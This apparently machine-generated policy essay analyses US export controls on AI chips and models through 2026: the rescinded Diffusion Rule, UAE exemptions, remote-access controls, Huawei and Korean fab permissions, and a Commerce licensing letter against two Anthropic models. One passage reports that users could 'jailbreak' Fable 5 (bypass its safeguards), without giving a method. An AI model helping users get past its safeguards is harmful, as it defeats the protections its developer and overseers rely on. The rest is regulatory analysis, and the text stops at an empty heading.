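On January 13, 2025, a week before it left office, the Biden administration announced the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule required a license to export advanced AI chips to any country, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025). It also covered the weights of closed AI models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, BIS wanted to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while still supplying countries and companies that accepted its security conditions.

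The rule sorted countries into three tiers. Companies from 18 close allies could get chips with few restrictions. Countries under a US arms embargo, including China, remained almost entirely shut out. The middle tier covered most of the world, and the rule limited how much computing power each country in it could import. BIS could approve trusted data center operators in advance as validated end users, which let them buy outside those limits without a license for each shipment.

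An exception for small orders let a buyer outside the embargoed countries receive a set amount, equal to more than 1,500 Nvidia H100 chips, each year without a license. The buyer had to certify that it would follow the terms, and larger shipments required advance notice to BIS, according to a summary on JD Supra. A university in Indonesia could probably have bought everything it needed this way.

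Exporters were due to start complying with most of the rule on May 15, 2025. On May 13, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would rescind it and issue a replacement "in the future", according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. The decision came amid protests from industry and from US partners and allies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

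BIS sent a planned replacement for the Diffusion Rule to the White House budget office in February 2026, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB* (2026). In July, Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that the administration no longer intended to replace the rule, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026). The Diffusion Rule remained in the regulations, unenforced, until November 19, 2026, when another rule rescinded most of it.

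### Eighteen months without enforcement

Non-enforcement relieved a whole class of exporters at once, without applications or a list of recipients. It also left a gap for Chinese companies. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand had become leading importers of American AI chips, and that Chinese companies appeared to be free to rent computing power there.

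The legal protection was weak, as Barron and Rakoff's distinction between immunity and non-enforcement would suggest. In May 2026 BIS told exporters that it had never suspended a 2023 license requirement (Mondaq 2026). They still needed a license to supply any company headquartered in China, even if the chips went to its office in Singapore.

In November BIS went further, claiming that the 2023 requirement had always applied if a Chinese company was the main remote user of a data center, with more than half of its computing power. Companies that had violated it "should submit a voluntary self disclosure", according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Yet BIS had previously advised that selling computing capacity as a service fell outside its regulations, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out. A data center operator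 who had relied on that advice could now face penalties.

### Named recipients in the United Arab Emirates

Two days after BIS dropped the Diffusion Rule, the United States and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) agreed on a framework for technology cooperation. It included a 1-gigawatt AI data center in Abu Dhabi, part of a planned 5-gigawatt cluster. BIS continued to enforce its license requirement on AI chips for a group of countries that included the UAE, so buyers there still needed permission.

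BIS changed this on July 10, 2026, with the rule published as the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). It moved the UAE into Country Group A:5, a favored group that includes NATO countries and other allies. The move could have opened the UAE to AI chips generally. BIS instead kept the license requirement and exempted three kinds of recipients:

- agencies of the UAE government, including the armed forces, but not state-owned corporations or government contractors
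- two Emirati AI companies, G42 and Core42
- certain AI companies with headquarters in the United States, along with their subsidiaries

*US makes it easier to export certain military items, AI chips* (2026), a Reuters report in Gulf Times, lists Amazon, Apple and xAI among the American companies that no longer need licenses in the UAE. Other companies there can ask BIS to add them to the list. BIS decides case by case, considering US security and foreign policy as well as the company's record and ability to comply.

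G42 and Core42 are exempt until April 6, 2027. If they have not "become U.S. companies" by then, they must apply to keep the exemption. Morgan Lewis notes that the rule does not define this phrase. It could mean registering a company in Delaware, moving the headquarters or selling a majority of the shares to Americans. Whoever decides what counts will therefore have a good deal of power over whether the exemption continues.

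BIS also "intends to favorably review" license applications involving MGX, another Emirati company. This policy is close to the opposite of a presumption of denial, and it applies to one named firm. Because it appears in the rule's introduction and not in the regulation itself, MGX still needs a license for each transaction, and BIS could drop the policy without amending the regulation.

Being on the list does not override separate bans on certain buyers and uses, and an exporter who ships chips knowing they will be diverted still breaks the law. Some Emirati companies had already adopted physical security, cybersecurity and anti-diversion measures to meet the terms of earlier US approvals.

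BIS expected the rule to save about 50 license applications a year and $950 in paperwork. The change could still be large, because a few applications can cover many chips. BIS's licenses for China covered hundreds of thousands of chips in just 21 applications.

The UAE's membership in Group A:5 has also brought benefits that the July rule did not mention. Under the November 2026 rule, chip designers from outside certain favored countries cannot become "authorized" designers, which makes it harder for factories to supply them. Holland & Knight notes that this excludes Israeli companies. Group A:5 countries are among those favored, so Emirati designers appear to qualify unless another provision excludes them. The UAE government may also avoid some mandatory filings when it invests in American technology companies, according to Morgan Lewis.

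### What the reasons and the timing can prove

BIS justified the July rule by citing the UAE's military cooperation against Iran, its export control system and its investments in the United States, which BIS valued at over $1 trillion. BIS also has an export control officer stationed in the country. These reasons may justify treating the UAE well, but nothing in the rule explains why BIS chose G42, Core42 and MGX over other Emirati companies.

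The UAE is the only member of Group A:5 that belongs to none of the multilateral export control regimes, Gulf Times reported. Saudi Arabia and Israel are not in the group, though Israel would have a strong claim to membership if military cooperation with the United States were enough. The investment may explain the UAE's inclusion, but so may the May 2025 framework, which had already committed the UAE and the United States to cooperate on AI.

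In May 2025, BIS abandoned the Diffusion Rule, which would have limited chip sales to the UAE. Two days later, the US and the UAE concluded a deal to expand those sales. The deal and the rule's compliance deadline explain the timing equally well. Exporters were due to start complying on May 15, so BIS had to act that week if it wanted to spare them.

The same caution applies to reports of Emirati money in World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's crypto company. A payment made before a favorable decision could have influenced it, but a later payment could have done so only if someone had promised it beforehand. Timing alone cannot show that a payment did influence the decision. Stronger evidence would be a record that officials discussed the payment while deciding on the chips, or that they gave the UAE terms they had refused to a comparable buyer.

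The investment that BIS openly cited raises a different issue. A government that gives a large investor better access may be bargaining for its own country, and the money need not enrich any official, so this is not capture by an industry. But it encourages other buyers to offer investment when they want chips, even though investment has little to do with whether the chips will be secure.

### What the November 2026 rule restricts

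On November 16, 2026, BIS filed an interim final rule, a type of rule that takes effect before the agency considers public comments. It took effect three days later and contains two main controls. The first covers data centers anywhere in the world that rent computing power to companies from Macau or from 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The second requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who the data center's customers are.

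The data center control applies above 12,000,000 units of "aggregate TPP" (total processing performance), a measure BIS also uses in its January 2026 rule on chips for China. Nvidia rates the H100 at about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. The threshold is therefore equivalent to about 760 H100s. The Vanguard USA (2026) cites a TechCrunch estimate of about 750.

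Suppose a data center in Japan rents 400 H100s to one Chinese company and 300 to another. The total is about 11.1 million TPP, so the control does not apply. If a third Chinese company rents 100 more, the total rises to about 12.6 million and the operator needs a license. The operator cannot avoid the license requirement by moving some chips to a second site if the two sites are networked to work as one. With chips twice as fast as the H100, the operator would reach the threshold at about 380.

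WilmerHale calls the threshold notably low and points out that the Diffusion Rule's small-order exception let companies export more than twice as much. The comparison is loose, because that exception covered chips that a permitted buyer could own, while the new threshold covers what Chinese and other restricted companies can rent. But it shows how early BIS now wants to be involved. The chips BIS had licensed for Tencent came to about 200 times the number of H100s that would trigger the new control.

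The control can also apply to chips that left the United States long ago. If a data center changes its customers and crosses the threshold, BIS treats the change as a new transfer that needs permission, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Data centers already above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions". BIS reviews these applications case by case, so within three months it could decide which foreign data centers keep their Chinese customers.

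It is unclear whether BIS has the authority to do all this. It had supported a bill that would have let it control remote access, apparently because it believed it needed new legislation, but Congress never passed the bill. BIS described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale sees as a sign that agencies disagreed over whether to issue it. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

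The unusual authorship matters for theories of capture because a company that had won over BIS would still have had to persuade two other parts of the government. It also makes responsibility for each exemption harder to trace.

### The exemption for US companies

The license requirement for the five countries does not apply if the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States. The supplier must send BIS monthly reports detailing the products. Amazon could therefore equip a data center in Malaysia without a license, while a Malaysian competitor would have to apply for one and wait.

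This is an advantage of the kind Stigler described. The November rule abolished the small-order exception, which might have reduced the effect. The old exception helped any small buyer outside the embargoed countries, while the new one depends on where the company has its headquarters.

BIS will judge other applicants partly by how well their country controls exports and cooperates with American enforcement, according to Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power*. A Malaysian company has little influence over either. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries to the list after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). American companies could therefore gain the same advantage in more markets without any change to their exemption.

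The distinction has a reasonable security justification. American companies have assets and executives that US courts can reach, so BIS can punish them more easily if chips disappear. The exemption covers only the five-country requirement, so an American company that rents more than the threshold to Chinese customers still needs a license, like any other company. If the large cloud companies had been able to dictate the rule, they would presumably have exempted themselves from that control too.

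### The exemption for recommender systems

The second exemption covers data centers that provide computing power to Chinese and other restricted companies only for commercial recommender systems. The exporter must report the arrangement to BIS, and the systems must be "exclusively designed and exclusively used to rank, filter, or suggest" products, services or content. Systems that generate new content, or contain an AI model that can, do not qualify.

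The data center control restricts computing only for companies from the embargoed countries and Macau, so only those companies and their suppliers need this exemption. The likely beneficiaries are Chinese online retailers and social media companies, such as ByteDance, and the data centers that rent to them. Nvidia and AMD also gain if those data centers buy more chips.

Recommending products to shoppers poses less of a security risk than training a powerful AI model, but the same chips can do both, and a supplier cannot tell from an order which software a customer will run next year. The word "exclusively" makes the exemption narrow on paper, but its effect depends on whether BIS can check the reports. The ban on generative models could also become harder to maintain. A retailer that adds a language model to its recommendation tool would lose the exemption, so retailers will have a reason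 to ask for a broader definition.

In BIS (2026), the bureau said the rule as a whole was meant to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around its restrictions on chip exports. The announcement gives no reason for either exemption and names no company that asked for one.

Public comments on the November rule may show who wants to keep or widen the exemptions. They will not settle who asked for them, because the comment period, which runs until January 19, 2027, began only when the rule took effect. Companies' comments on the Diffusion Rule, filed by May 2025, are a better place to look for earlier requests. Lobbying reports are too, although they often include the subject and agency but not the wording a company wanted.

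### Written exemptions compared with licenses

By the end of November 2026, favored buyers had several kinds of relief from the controls on AI chips.

| Recipient or use | What the recipient has | End date |
|---|---|---|
| UAE government agencies | Chips without a license | None stated |
| G42 and Core42 | Chips without a license | April 6, 2027, unless they become US companies or win a new approval |
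| Listed US companies in the UAE | Chips without a license | None stated |
| MGX | Favorable review of license applications | None stated |
| US companies in the five added countries | Chips without a license if the supplier reports monthly | None stated |
| Recommender systems for Chinese and other restricted companies | Exemption from the data center control if the exporter reports | None stated |

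A written exemption has the advantage of being public. Anyone could read the UAE list when BIS published it, whereas the buyers of H200 chips remained confidential until press reports and a House committee revealed them. Ideally, an exemption also treats everyone in its class alike. The recommender exemption does this because any company that meets the definition can use it. The exemption for American companies does too, though its class is narrower.

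BIS chose the companies on the UAE list one by one, as it would for a license, but gave them a lasting exemption from having to apply again. This favors the listed companies over their competitors.

BIS also gives up some control over quantity. With licenses for China, officials could grant Alibaba far fewer chips than it sought. They cannot do this when a company on the UAE list places an order, because the company does not submit an application. BIS may learn from the monthly reports on American companies in the other five countries that shipments are growing quickly, but the exemption already permits those shipments.

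An exemption without an end date lasts until someone repeals it, which is easier for BIS than it would be for Congress. BIS doesn't have to ask for comments first, so it can remove an exemption as quickly as it created one. But by then companies will have built data centers under the exemption, which makes repeal politically harder. It was easier for BIS to abolish the Diffusion Rule's exceptions for trusted operators and small orders, because it had never enforced the rule that made them necessary. It kept one exception from that rule, for companies that manufacture advanced computing equipment.

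## Temporary permissions for Huawei's suppliers and for foreign chip factories in China

Two earlier temporary permissions from BIS ran far past their first deadlines. In 2019 it gave 90 days of relief to companies that dealt with Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and telecom equipment. In 2022 it gave the foreign owners of chip factories in China a year of relief from new controls on chipmaking equipment. An end date should keep an exemption from becoming permanent, because the relief lapses unless an official renews it. Officials later cut both permissions back without a vote in Congress.

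### The temporary license for Huawei's customers

On May 16, 2019, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added Huawei and 68 of its affiliates outside the United States to the Entity List, according to the bureau's *Temporary General License* (2019). Suppliers need a license to send American goods, software or technology to a company on that list, and BIS had adopted a presumption of denial for Huawei.

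Four days later BIS issued a temporary general license, which works like a waiver because anyone who meets its terms can use it without applying. It let companies keep existing Huawei networks running and support phones already on the market. The original version also let them tell Huawei about security flaws in equipment already in use and work with it on 5G standards, according to the law firm Akin Gump. A chip maker that wanted to sell Huawei parts for a new phone still had to apply for an individual license.

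BIS extended the general license five times.

| Decision | End date after the decision | Time added |
|---|---|---|
| May 2019 (original license) | August 19, 2019 | 91 days |
| August 2019 | November 18, 2019 | 91 days |
| November 2019 | February 16, 2020 | 90 days |
| February 2020 | April 1, 2020 | 45 days |
| March 2020 | May 15, 2020 | 44 days |
| May 2020 | August 13, 2020 | 90 days |

The license lasted 451 days, about five times its original term. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) clarified some of the terms in August 2019. The next two extensions changed only the expiration date, according to summaries in Visual Compliance (2019) and Visual Compliance (2020). In March 2020 BIS asked for public comments on future extensions. It was still reviewing them when it granted the last extension in May, according to Visual Compliance (2020).

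The U.S. Department of Commerce said the last extension would help telecom providers and users of Huawei devices, "particularly those in rural U.S. communities", while they switched to other suppliers. The providers had bought the equipment before the blacklisting, and an abrupt cutoff could have left their customers without service. The department also told companies to determine the "specific, quantifiable impact" of losing the license and to prepare individual applications. This was sensible because a provider that must quantify its loss can less easily rely on a general claim of hardship.

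The number of Huawei affiliates covered by the license rose from 68 to 114 during these months because BIS was adding affiliates to the Entity List and extending the license to them.

The May extension ran until August 13 (Federal Register, 2020), and this time BIS let the license expire. A few days later, it removed the license from its regulations and added 38 more Huawei affiliates to the Entity List, as the law firm Thompson Hine (2020) explained. The rule that made these changes, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020), also tightened the controls on foreign-made products that depend on American technology.

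BIS made the temporary license's permission for cybersecurity work permanent, according to Hogan Lovells. This makes sense on security grounds, since a flaw in a Huawei router can harm the Americans who use it.

### The individual licenses that followed

Individual licenses were worth much more to American suppliers. In October 2021 Congress released figures on license approvals involving Huawei and SMIC from November 2020 to April 2021. SMIC is China's biggest chip manufacturer, and BIS had put it on the Entity List in December 2020.

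| | Sales to Huawei | Sales to SMIC |
|---|---|---|
| Licenses approved | 113 | 188 |
| Value | $61 billion | Nearly $42 billion |
| Share of requests approved | 69% | Over 90% |
| Licenses for non-sensitive goods | 80 | 121 |

The approval rates were far higher than the government's blacklisting of the two companies would suggest. Defenders of the approvals said that most of the licenses covered non-sensitive goods, as the last row shows, and that companies use only about half of all the licenses they receive.

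The first point is fair, because an Entity List restriction can cover ordinary products that other Chinese companies buy freely, so many of these approvals probably posed little risk. But the reply relies on the number of licenses rather than their dollar value. It leaves 33 licenses for Huawei and 67 for SMIC, and a few of those could account for much of the combined $103 billion. The point about unused licenses has the same weakness, because the unused half could be mostly small licenses or mostly large ones. Like the 2026 figures on AI chips for China, these totals show what companies were allowed to sell.

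The end of the general license in August 2020 was a poor guide to Huawei's access to American products. Within months, BIS was approving billions of dollars of sales to the company through confidential individual licenses. These did not replace the general license, since they mostly served different companies and purposes. They were also harder for outsiders to follow, and a BIS license usually lasts four years, compared with 90 days for the original general license.

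In January 2021, in the last days of Trump's first term, BIS told Intel and other Huawei suppliers that it was revoking some of their licenses. In May 2024, under President Biden and five years after Huawei was added to the Entity List, it revoked licenses that had allowed Intel and Qualcomm to sell chips to Huawei for laptops and phones. Republican lawmakers had complained the month before, when Huawei released a laptop with a new Intel processor.

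### From one year to an open-ended status for chip factories

The October 2022 controls restricted the supply of American chipmaking equipment to advanced factories in China, including those owned by companies from allied countries. Samsung made storage chips (NAND) in Xi'an. SK Hynix, the other large South Korean memory maker, made working memory (DRAM) in Wuxi and storage chips in Dalian. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes chips for Nvidia and many others, had a plant in Nanjing.

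These companies had invested before the controls existed. SK Hynix agreed in 2020 to buy Intel's Dalian factory for $9 billion and took control of it shortly before the United States imposed the restrictions, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne's *SK Hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026). A factory that cannot replace its tools soon falls behind, so applying the rule strictly would have destroyed much of that purchase's value.

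BIS gave the companies one-year permissions in October 2022. A year later it extended the relief for Samsung and SK Hynix by expanding their pre-approved status as validated end users. Global Trade Alert (2025), a database of trade measures, dates Samsung's extension to October 13, 2023. The new status had no end date, and *SK hynix faces dilemma between Solidigm investment, Chinese plant expansion* (Nam, 2026) describes it as effectively letting SK Hynix bring in American equipment indefinitely.

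BIS said it had worked closely with the South Korean government to avoid harmful disruptions to semiconductor supply chains, according to Export Compliance Daily (2025). An allied government's request can be a good reason for an exemption, even when that country's companies want much the same thing. The United States also had its own interest, since its companies buy memory chips from Samsung and SK Hynix.

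On August 29, 2025, BIS announced that it was withdrawing validated end-user status from Samsung, SK Hynix and the former Intel factory, effective December 31 (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China*, 2025). A committee with members from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments made the decision. BIS gave no reason for it in the notice and did not ask for public comments. The law firm ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Revokes VEU Authorizations for Foreign-Owned Chip Factories in China* describes the affected owners as South Korean and Taiwanese, although the August notice named only the three factories. Techzine's *U.S. grants Samsung and SK Hynix temporary leeway in China* reported that TSMC's status would end at the same time.

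The Commerce Department publicly called the arrangement a "Biden-era loophole", although BIS had published the permission and listed every factory by name. The department's real objection was probably that the permission let the companies modernize their Chinese plants as well as maintain them.

BIS expected the withdrawal to produce 1,000 more license applications a year. It then chose a less burdensome arrangement, giving Samsung and SK Hynix annual licenses for 2026. These let suppliers ship limited quantities of certain equipment to keep the factories running. BIS had said in 2025 that it would not approve equipment for expanding capacity or upgrading technology.

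### Upgrades under a policy against upgrades

In October 2026 Reuters reported that Samsung and SK Hynix were upgrading their Chinese factories anyway. Storage chips are built in layers, and more layers let a chip hold more data. Samsung planned to move its Xi'an plant from chips with about 200 layers to chips with 286, and to process 40,000 wafers a month with the new technology by December 2027. SK Hynix wanted to go from 192 layers to at least 240 in Dalian. The companies said they were consulting closely with the US government, and Samsung said its plan complied with US rules, according to the Straits Times version of the report, *Samsung, SK Hynix upgrading China plants to make more advanced chips*.

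Samsung also said it was not expanding production capacity. This may well be true of the number of wafers the plant can process, but moving from 200 layers to 286 could yield roughly 40% more storage from each wafer if nothing else about the chips changed. Maintenance is also hard to distinguish from upgrading when a company replaces a worn-out machine with a newer model.

Reuters could not determine how much of the work BIS had licensed. One source said SK Hynix had permission to make chips with up to 240 layers in Dalian, and BIS referred questions to its 2025 statement. The companies may have obtained permission for more than the stated policy allows, or they may be relying on equipment that needs no new license. Under the old system, the public could see which factories had open-ended permission. The annual licenses are stricter, but they are confidential under ECRA, so outsiders cannot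 easily tell whether BIS is following its own limits.

Samsung and SK Hynix can argue for looser limits on their Chinese factories because they are losing market share to a Chinese competitor. Yangtze Memory Technologies raised its share of China's market for storage chips from 28% in 2025 to 38.5% in the second quarter of 2026, while Samsung fell from 36% to 33.5% and SK Hynix from 20% to 17%. Yangtze might have gained share anyway, but if American controls hold back only the foreign factories' modernization, they help the kind of company they are meant to restrain. The same figures can also support tighter controls on equipment for Yangtze, so they don't settle what BIS should do about Samsung and SK Hynix.

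### The Dalian expansion and the 2027 licenses

SK Hynix has asked to go beyond upgrades and install American equipment in an empty clean room at its second Dalian plant. It argues that this should count as using an existing building, but American officials appear to regard it as an expansion.

The company has linked the request to an investment in the United States. Its American subsidiary, Solidigm, is considering two factories in New York, costing about $45 billion, and says more production in Dalian would help pay for them. According to unnamed sources in the AsiaOne report, Solidigm's executives met Commerce officials nearly ten times between late August and early November 2026. They also worked with the department to revise their license applications. Commerce Secretary Lutnick and Kessler, the head of BIS, seemed excited about the New York plan at the first meeting.

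Access on this scale did not bring quick approval, which would have looked suspicious. In late October Kessler was still telling the company that he did not want more American tools going to China for upgrades or expansion, and by early November Commerce had neither approved nor refused the request. SK Hynix would also need a waiver from the Treasury Department's restrictions on investment in China, and the Treasury was waiting to see what Commerce did.

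A local official in New York hoped for an answer within weeks because a federal tax credit for the investment was due to expire at year's end. Leland Miller, a member of a congressional commission on China, expected the White House to make the final decision. *SK Hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions*, the same Reuters report as published in The Standard, described the question as how far the administration would bend security rules to bring chipmaking to the United States.

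Lee (2026), in *US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea*, points out that Washington wants South Korean companies to build in the United States while its controls impose heavy costs on the same companies' plants in China. These aims do conflict, but it does not follow that BIS should license the Dalian expansion. If BIS counts SK Hynix's US investment in the company's favor, other companies will learn to offer factories in exchange for licenses.

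The ordinary maintenance license for 2027 was also unsettled. SK Hynix and Commerce were still negotiating it in early November, less than two months before the 2026 license was due to run out.

Congress may write some of the factories' relief into law. The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in April 2026, would press allied governments to adopt American restrictions on chipmaking equipment for China. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang's potential exit casts shadow over Korea's AI road map* (2026) reports that the draft exempts equipment exports to existing foreign-owned plants in China. Because the wording covers "exports", it is unclear whether a supplier could also repair the plants' machines or update their software.

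By November lawmakers had added the bill to a version of the annual defense bill. Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* reported that its place in the final text was still undecided in early December. BIS removed the validated-end-user status on its own in 2025, but it could not do the same with the exemption if it passes. However, the exemption would apply to the bill's own restrictions, so BIS could presumably still require annual licenses.

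### Why the relief lasted, and what ended it

Companies' existing investments explain much of the renewal in both cases. The case for extending the temporary license weakened as rural carriers replaced their Huawei equipment, but a chip factory needs new tools for as long as it operates, so the case for renewing its permission persists. Allied governments also argued on the factories' behalf. By the end of 2026, the factories' relief, which BIS first granted for one year, will have lasted more than four years.

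How long these permissions lasted depended much more on what officials wanted than on their written terms, though two cases cannot establish a general rule. BIS moved Huawei's deadline five times, and it withdrew the factories' open-ended status after only about 26 months.

The executive could also narrow the relief. BIS ended the Huawei license while tightening other controls on the company, and the factories lost their status only after a change of administration. Suppliers still got individual licenses and the factories got annual ones, so neither decision shows that companies had lost their influence.

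Annual licenses give officials a regular chance to refuse, but also to ask for something in return. SK Hynix has been negotiating its 2027 maintenance license with the same department that wants the company to put factories in New York.

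## Frontier models restricted and released by government letter

No federal statute requires an AI company to get permission before it releases a model. But in June 2026 the Commerce Department used ECRA, the law that governs chip exports, to impose a license requirement on two models made by Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude AI systems. Anthropic switched both models off for every customer. Eighteen days later Commerce withdrew the requirement without having published criteria for imposing or lifting it.

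### Executive Order 14409

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which invites developers to let the government examine a model for up to 30 days before a wider release if the model reaches a set level of skill at cyber operations. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) advised developers to prepare for classified benchmarking and to consider allowing for the 30 days in their release schedules.

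The order expressly bars reading this review as a licensing or clearance requirement (The Washington Times, 2026). Trump had planned to sign a broader version on May 21 but postponed it, saying he disliked "certain aspects" of it. *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the delay followed calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders. The earlier draft also described the review as voluntary, so if Mitchell's account is right, industry leaders helped shrink a program that no company had to join. However, a secondhand report of phone calls cannot show which provisions they persuaded him to drop.

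### Eighteen days under license

Ten days after Trump signed the order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, an is-informed letter requiring a license before any export or transfer of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the company's most capable models, to a foreign person anywhere. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Export law treats giving a foreign national access to controlled technology as a "deemed export" even inside the United States, so the letter also covered a Canadian customer living in Ohio. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties.

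Anthropic disabled the models for all customers the same day, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. The order concerned foreigners, but Americans lost access too, presumably because Anthropic could not quickly sort its users by nationality.

Lutnick relied on a section of ECRA that allows interim controls on emerging technologies, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*. He also cited controls on civilian technology that a foreign military could use for intelligence. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) points out that these laws had governed transfers of technology, while the letter applied them to the mere use of a model. Someone who uses Fable 5 receives its answers but not its weights. BIS took a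 similar step in November, when it extended its chip controls to computing power that Chinese companies rent.

Accounts of the government's reason for the restrictions differ. Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026) reports that the government acted after learning that users could "jailbreak" Fable 5 (bypass its safeguards). Reuters obtained the letter and reported a concern that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models, according to Kim's *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'* (2026). Bloomberg also saw a copy and found that it gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). All three accounts can be true if Lutnick named a danger without offering evidence that these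 models created it. Anthropic called the response "disproportionate" and warned that the same approach could "halt all new model deployments for all frontier model providers."

On June 26 Lutnick lifted the controls on Mythos 5 for a list of approved entities, and on June 30 he withdrew the controls on both models. Anthropic restored access the next day. Lutnick based the withdrawal on BIS's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. That wording ties the decision to the facts of late June, and Commerce remained free to reevaluate the models and send another letter.

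### What Anthropic gave for its release

A waiver usually relaxes a general rule. Here a single official restricted a single firm and then lifted the restriction, but the firm was in much the same position as one seeking a waiver, because its business depended on satisfying one office. It had no published test to meet, whereas Nvidia can read the conditions in the January 2026 chip rule.

Lutnick's June 26 letter is the best evidence of what Anthropic offered. He wrote that talks with the company had produced "significant progress" and that it had "committed to work with the U.S. government on protocols and standards and releases." He did not elaborate, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The promise about releases could mean anything from giving officials advance notice to giving them a say in when Anthropic's next models come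 out. None of the accounts mentions a payment, whereas Nvidia and AMD promised 15% of revenue in 2025.

Anthropic could sell both models freely before June 12 and again after June 30, but it now had to cooperate with the government in some form. That left it worse off than before the restriction, which suggests extraction rather than capture. But the record would look the same if a careful safety official had found a dangerous flaw and insisted on a repair. To tell which happened, an outsider would need to know how serious the jailbreak was, what Anthropic changed and what it promised. Rival developers gained 18 days without competition from the two models, though there is no evidence that any of them asked for the restriction.

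The government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. A request leaves even less of a record than a letter. The official who makes it does not have to cite a statute, and a court has no order to set aside. A company that expects to deal with the same officials again still has good reason to agree.

### A customer's lawsuit and questions from Congress

Anthropic's executives held talks with officials, and one of the company's customers challenged the letter in court. Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its platform on Fable 5, sued in Washington on June 23 and asked a judge to vacate the order. It claimed "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) adds that Legion accused the government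 of exceeding its authority under ECRA. Commerce withdrew the controls a week after Legion sued, which left little for a judge to vacate, and ECRA limits court review of export decisions in any case.

Like the drug companies Epstein describes, Anthropic may have hesitated to sue an agency it would have to deal with again. It had, however, already filed two lawsuits over restrictions the Pentagon placed on it earlier in 2026. MeriTalk reports that courts in California and Washington reached conflicting results.

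A June 18 congressional letter, the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), said the June 12 decision appeared to be "a significant new application of export control authorities." In July, BIS head Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that other agencies had not reviewed the controls and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026). By contrast, a committee of four departments decided in 2025 to withdraw the Korean chip factories' status.

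Kessler also called the restrictions a step toward objective, government-wide standards for reviewing frontier models (Swift, 2026, *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards*). If so, Commerce restricted the models before it had those standards.

### The unpublished review framework

The executive order gave agencies 60 days to work out how the voluntary review would operate. They met the August 1 deadline, but the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). Days earlier, Hess (2026), in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, listed basic questions that were still open, including what counts as a frontier model and whether the review was truly voluntary.

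By September the big AI companies had read the framework, while the White House had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that a coalition from the left and the right wanted the framework published. A large developer can plan a launch around rules it has read, while a small one may face a delay it could not foresee. This advantage exists whether or not anybody lobbied for it. Officials have a fair reason to keep some of the tests secret, because developers could train their models to pass them, but that reason does not apply to the definition of a covered model.

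The framework was still secret on October 13, when Adam Conner called the arrangement a "de facto AI model licensing system" in *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), written for the legal affairs site Lawfare. He asked which models the framework covers, who has access to its text and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. His label contradicts the wording of the executive order, but the events of June support it. A developer that declines a voluntary review knows that Commerce can respond with a letter. The White House appears not to have released the framework by early December.

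Anthropic, OpenAI and four other companies signed a separate White House accord on September 29, promising internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight. On December 3 they agreed with officials to hire the auditors by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, and nothing published shows that Commerce treats companies more leniently for signing it.

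### Two proposals for a statutory power

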